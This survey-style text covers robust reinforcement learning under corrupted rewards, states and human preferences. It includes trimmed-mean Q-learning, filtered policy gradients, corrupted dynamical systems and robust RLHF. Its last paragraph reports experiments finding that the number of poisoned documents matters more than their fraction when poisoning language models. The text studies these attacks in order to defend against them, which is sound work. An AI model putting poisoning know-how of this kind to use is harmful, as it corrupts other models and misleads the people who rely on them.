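In reinforcement learning, an action affects which choices come next as well as the current reward, whereas in a bandit problem it affects only the current reward. For example, a delivery robot that turns into a side street has different options a minute later. At each step, the learner sees a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′. It tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ for some discount factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

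### How one false reward spreads

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. This is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After each step, the learner updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where η is the step size. The maximum is the learner's current estimate of everything that follows. Using it saves waiting for the later rewards, but it also carries errors from one state to another.

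Suppose the robot always travels from A to B to C, and only C gives a reward. The table starts out correct, η is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. One reward that is 1,000 too high raises the estimate for C by 100. On the next trip, the estimate for B rises by 9, although every reward on that trip is uncorrupted. One trip later, B's estimate is 16.2 too high and A's is 0.8 too high.

These errors fade if all later rewards are uncorrupted. If corrupted rewards keep arriving and shift the average reward in every state by b, the values shift by b/(1 − γ), which is 10b for γ = 0.9.

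### Trimming the rewards

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, protect Q-learning against Huber contamination of the rewards. With probability ε in each step, an adversary replaces the reward with any number it likes, but the learner always sees the true states. The honest rewards only need a finite variance. In each step, the algorithm does the following:

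1. Add the observed reward to a list of all past rewards for that state and action.
2. Split the list in half. Use one half to set an upper and a lower cut-off, and average the rewards in the other half that lie between them.
3. If the size of this average exceeds a threshold, replace it with 0.
4. Use the result in place of r in the Q-learning update.

Step 2 is a trimmed mean, and splitting the list keeps the cut-offs independent of the rewards that are averaged. Step 3 is needed because the trimmed mean's guarantee can fail with a small probability, and a single extreme estimate would then spread through the table. The threshold is a known bound on the rewards' mean and spread, plus a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. During an initial period the threshold is 0, so the algorithm ignores all rewards. With 250 combinations of state and action that occur equally often, and a failure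 probability of 1%, this period takes up about 360,000 of the first million steps.

After T steps, the largest error in the table is, with high probability, of order

σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ)),

plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T. Here σ bounds both the size of the mean rewards and their spread, and λ is the share of steps in which the rarest combination of state and action occurs.

No algorithm can guarantee an error below order σ√ε/(1 − γ), even if it sees a reward for every state and action at every step. To prove this, Maity and Mitra construct two problems whose true values differ by that amount but whose contaminated rewards look the same. The √ε also appears when estimating a mean with only the variance bounded, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up the error over future steps. If the uncorrupted rewards contain no noise, however, the error can vanish, because more than half the rewards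 on each list are exactly right and the median is therefore the true reward.

A second version of the algorithm doesn't need the bound on the rewards. Its threshold grows like a power of t, so it eventually exceeds the right bound. Another version handles data from one continuous run, where successive states depend on each other. It uses only every τ-th step, with τ large enough for the samples to be nearly independent. All versions need an upper bound on ε.

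### Batches and false states

The upper bound has a factor of 1/λ that the lower bound lacks. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, remove this factor by updating the table far less often. They also allow the adversary to falsify the next state with probability εₛ, in addition to the reward with probability εᵣ.

The algorithm divides the run into long epochs and leaves the table unchanged within each. When an epoch ends, it updates the whole table once. For every state and action, the update uses a trimmed mean of the rewards, clipped to a threshold, and the average of max Q(s′, a′) over the next states observed in that epoch.

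False states do limited damage. A false state is still one of the states in the table, so its value lies in the same range as all the others, and the width of that range is of order σ/(1 − γ). False states can therefore shift the average by at most order εₛσ/(1 − γ). Adding this up over future steps contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The error that remains after many steps is of the order of the larger of

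σ√εᵣ/(1 − γ) and σεₛ/(1 − γ)².

The table gives these errors for σ = 1, γ = 0.9 and 250 equally common combinations of state and action, without constants.

| Contamination rate | False rewards, update in every step | False rewards, batched | False states, batched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 25 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 250 | 1 | 1 |

No true value can exceed 10 in this example, so the bounds in the second column guarantee nothing. The batched method matches the lower bound for false rewards. That lower bound doesn't cover false states, so a better method may exist for those.

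As with regression and bandits, the guarantee requires the false rewards to occur at random, because an adversary who picked the steps could falsify all the data on a rare combination. The batched method also needs a lot of data, because every combination must occur often enough in every epoch. In this example, its theorem applies only after about 190 million steps.

Both papers bound the final error, not regret. A fixed policy collects the data, and the bounds don't account for the rewards it earns. Acting on a table with an error of e can reduce value by up to 2e/(1 − γ), which is 20e for γ = 0.9, so even an error of 1 could be serious.

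In simulations of a grid with 25 states and ten actions, Maity and Mitra lowered up to 1% of the rewards by 10,000. Ordinary Q-learning had large errors, while the trimmed version stayed close to the true values. They found the same pattern when they tested the batched version on a grid with 100 states and 40 actions, using false rewards of −1,000,000 and false states drawn at random. Some of these tests used ε = 0.2, although the cut-offs in the theorem make sense only for ε below about 0.08. Random states are also a mild attack compared with what the theorem allows.

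The CliffWalking test shows why training rewards can be misleading. The learner has to walk past a cliff, and the penalty for falling off is 100. The adversary sometimes replaced this penalty with a huge positive reward, so a learner could collect high training rewards by falling off repeatedly. Maity and Mitra therefore judged the learned behaviour in separate runs with uncorrupted rewards.

### Filtering policy gradients

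Many practical methods adjust the policy directly instead of using a table. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combines such a method with the high-dimensional filter. The paper's adversary is stronger than Maity and Mitra's. It watches each episode as it happens, and can choose up to a fraction ε of the episodes and replace any of their rewards and next states.

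Their starting point is natural policy gradient, which is close to multiplicative weights. In each iteration the learner runs a batch of episodes with its current policy and fits a linear function w·φ(s, a) to the total rewards it observed, where φ(s, a) is a vector of known features. It then multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηw·φ(s, a)) and rescales. In effect, the learner runs Hedge over the actions in every state, with the fitted values as gains.

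The regret bound for Hedge then splits the policy's shortfall into two parts. One grows like √T over T iterations, so its average goes to zero. The other, which is the only part that requires robust statistics, is proportional to the square root of the regression's squared error.

If the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, ordinary least squares is good enough. Its squared error is of order ε, so the average shortfall is of order √ε. To handle false rewards of any size, Zhang and colleagues replace least squares with Sever, the gradient-based filter mentioned earlier. Sever fits w to the batch, then scores the data points as the high-dimensional filter does, but using the gradients of their losses. If the average score is too high, it removes every point above a random cut-off and refits w to the rest. Sever needs a fixed dataset, and it has one here because the learner collects a whole batch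 with the same policy before each update.

With Sever, the squared error of the regression is of order √ε, and the policy's average shortfall is of order ε^(1/4), which is far from the lower bound of ε/(2(1 − γ)). For ε = 0.01, ε^(1/4) is 0.32. The full bound also has a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9. Even if all its other factors were 1, the bound would be about 32, while the best possible value is 10. It would become informative only for ε below 0.0001.

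Unlike the Q-learning methods, this one doesn't require a known ε, but its episodes must start from a distribution that covers the situations a good policy would meet. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that explores by itself, but its error is of order d²ε^(1/7) for d features. With two features and ε = 0.01, d²ε^(1/7) is already above 2.

The experimental results looked much better than these bounds. Zhang and colleagues used neural networks to control six simulated robots and corrupted 1% of the episodes. The adversary reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by a factor between 1 and 64, chosen to do the most damage to each method. The ordinary method failed on all six tasks, while the filtered one performed about as well as the ordinary method does without an attack. In a separate demonstration with a factor of 100, a robot trained with the ordinary method learned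 to run backwards. On the hardest task, a humanoid, the ordinary method withstood factors up to 4, as the theory for bounded rewards suggests. The filter caught more false data as the factor grew, so an attacker who wanted to evade it would presumably choose less conspicuous rewards. Each result also comes from only three runs.

*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to environments that change in response to the policy, as when people adapt to a recommendation system. The learner retrains repeatedly on data with Huber contamination. It turns each sample into a gradient vector and combines the vectors with a robust mean estimator.

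If the goal is low regret during learning, a corruption budget is the more common model. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Lykouris and others for problems small enough to fit in a table. Its regret is of order C√T when C of T episodes are corrupt. With a million episodes, this bound becomes useless at C = 1,000, or 0.1% of the episodes.

### Corrupted dynamical systems

Engineers often model a changing system by xₜ₊₁ = A*xₜ + noise, where xₜ is a list of n measurements and A* is an unknown matrix. This model has no actions, but its data are dependent in the same way as in reinforcement learning. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) estimates A* from a single run of T steps in which s observations are false.

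Each false observation spoils two prediction errors, because xₜ is the outcome of one step and the starting point of the next. A natural version of least trimmed squares therefore minimises

Σ zₜzₜ₊₁‖xₜ₊₁ − Axₜ‖²,

where zₜ is 1 if the fit keeps observation t and 0 if it drops it. The products make it hard to choose the best z even when A is fixed. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi try four approximations, and alternate between choosing z and fitting A, much as SCRAM alternates between weights and predictors.

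Their theorem concerns a different estimator, which first drops every pair of neighbouring observations containing an implausibly large measurement. It then fits A together with a separate correction for each step, using a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero. If A* has k non-zero entries, the error over the whole matrix is of order √(k/T) + √(ns/T), up to logarithms. With n = 50 and 2% of the observations false, the second term is about 1, and more data at the same contamination rate would not reduce it. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi believe that the best possible error is proportional to ε, as it is for independent data, rather than to √ε.

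The theorem assumes that the choice of corrupted steps doesn't depend on the data, that s is known, and that disturbances to the system die out over time. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi explain that they did not use an iterative filter because its proofs rely on the points being independent. This reliance on independence is a basic obstacle to applying the high-dimensional filter to sequential data.

The experiments tested all the estimators on systems with 50 measurements, up to 800 steps and up to 10% false observations, created by adding very heavy-tailed noise at random times. A semidefinite approximation to the trimmed problem did best when few observations were false, and an approximation that relaxes the products zₜzₜ₊₁ did best at 10%. Neither approximation has a guarantee. The theorem needs far longer runs than these, since T must be at least of order k², and k was 150.

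A Kalman filter solves the opposite problem. It is given the dynamics and estimates the system's state from noisy observations. With one observation per step, no estimator can recover the true path exactly, even from uncorrupted data. *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) therefore compares its estimator with one that also has a list of the uncorrupted observations, and measures how likely each estimated path is given those observations alone. As with regret, the benchmark uses information that the learner lacks. If no observations are corrupted, the paper's estimator matches the Kalman smoother, the standard method for reconstructing a path from a complete record, with high probability.

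### Learning from a fallible expert

Sometimes the learner sees no rewards and must infer what someone wants from that person's choices. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* gives the example of a medical resident who watches an experienced doctor. Each patient has a set of possible treatments, each described by d features such as efficacy and recovery time. The doctor weighs the features by a hidden vector w*. The resident recommends a treatment, then sees what the doctor chose but not why. Regret is the total amount by which the resident's recommendations fall short of the doctor's choices, as measured by w*.

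The algorithm keeps an estimate p of w* and a matrix H that records how much it has learned in each direction. It starts with p = 0 and H = I. In each round it recommends the best treatment according to p. If the doctor chooses another one, let v be the vector of length 1 that points from the recommended treatment to the chosen one. The algorithm then updates

H ← H + (τ/u) vvᵀ, with u = √(vᵀH⁻¹v), and p ← p + αH⁻¹v,

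where τ and α are constants and the step for p uses the new H. The estimate moves towards what the doctor preferred, with smaller steps in directions it has already explored.

Dividing by u keeps the regret from growing with the number of rounds. In one dimension, u² then falls like 1/t², so its sum over all rounds is finite. Without the division, u² would fall like 1/t, and its sum would grow like log T. Because the regret bound depends on this sum, the regret with an infallible doctor is of order d over any number of rounds. An AI system called Cogentic found the main proof, with no human help after the initial prompt.

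The doctor may also make mistakes. A mistake matters only if the doctor's choice is worse, by the doctor's own criteria, than the resident's recommendation, and C limits the total size of these mistakes. Each one can push p away from w*, but the total push is proportional to C. With smaller values of α and τ, the regret on the remaining rounds is of order d + C. For d = 10 and C = 50, the constants in the proof give a regret of at most 880 on those rounds, whether there are 10,000 patients or a billion.

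This guarantee requires an upper bound on C. The regret is finite because the steps of p add up to a limited total distance. If the mistakes push p too far away, the remaining steps may be too short to bring it back, and regret then grows in proportion to T even if the doctor makes no more mistakes. Methods for a related problem, contextual search, adapt to an unknown C, but their regret grows with log T. It is an open question whether one algorithm can have regret of order d + C when C is unknown.

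### Corrupted human preferences

Developers often train language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The theory usually describes these judgments with a preference curve. The better one answer is than the other, the more likely people are to prefer it.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study reinforcement learning over T episodes, where the only feedback is one comparison per episode between what the learner just did and a fixed reference. An adversary sees each honest answer and can reverse up to C of them. The true reward is linear in d known features. To avoid rare disasters, the learner maximises the average total reward over the worst fraction ρ of outcomes, rather than over all outcomes.

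The defence is the weighting by uncertainty that He and colleagues used for linear bandits, with each weight fixed before the algorithm sees the answer. The regret is of order

(d/κ)√(T/ρ) + dC/(κρ),

up to logarithms, where κ is the smallest slope of the preference curve. For ρ = 1 and leaving out κ, this is the d√T + dC of linear bandits.

Concentrating on bad outcomes makes corruption more harmful. For ρ = 0.2, the first term rises by a factor of 2.2 and the corruption term by a factor of 5. The corruption term grows more because an error in a single bad outcome can count 1/ρ times as much as in the ordinary average. The weights still average 1 over all outcomes, which limits the effect of ordinary noise.

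The slope κ can matter even more. With the usual logistic curve, the slope is p(1 − p) when a fraction p of people prefer one option. It is 0.25 when people are evenly split and about 0.01 when 99% agree, so the bound is about 25 times larger if some comparisons are that one-sided. This is because, when nearly everyone agrees, it is hard to tell from comparisons how much better the preferred option is.

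Ni and Lai tested the method on a small problem with nine possible policies, two reward features and 6,000 episodes, of which the adversary reversed 20. Across four kinds of attack, the method's average regret was between 2,600 and 2,700, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that allows for corruption but weights all comparisons equally. When the learner also had to learn how its actions affect the state, from observations the adversary could not alter, average regret was about 3,600 for the method and 6,000 for the equal-weight version.

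A method that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than either robust method because it was less cautious. But its uncertainty estimates became unreliable. In all ten trials with 80 reversed answers, its confidence sets missed the true reward, while the robust methods' sets always contained it. So the robust methods give valid guarantees, but they may not give better results on a problem of this size and length.

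### The distance to large neural networks

Most of these theorems require a table or a linear model with known features. Robust Q-learning needs many samples of every state-action pair, but the same long text rarely recurs in a language model's data. A neural network also learns its own features, which false data can distort. The other assumptions, such as an upper bound on ε or C, or clean data that are stable enough for a filter, are hard to check.

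The filtered policy gradient worked with neural networks, but only with small ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that Sever must compute the main direction of a matrix with one row per data point and one column per parameter. For 1,000 data points and a billion parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries and takes up about four terabytes.

The contamination rate may also be the wrong measure of the danger. Under the bounds based on ε, a fixed number of false records does less harm as the dataset grows. But experiments published in 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggest that for language models, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their fraction of the training data.
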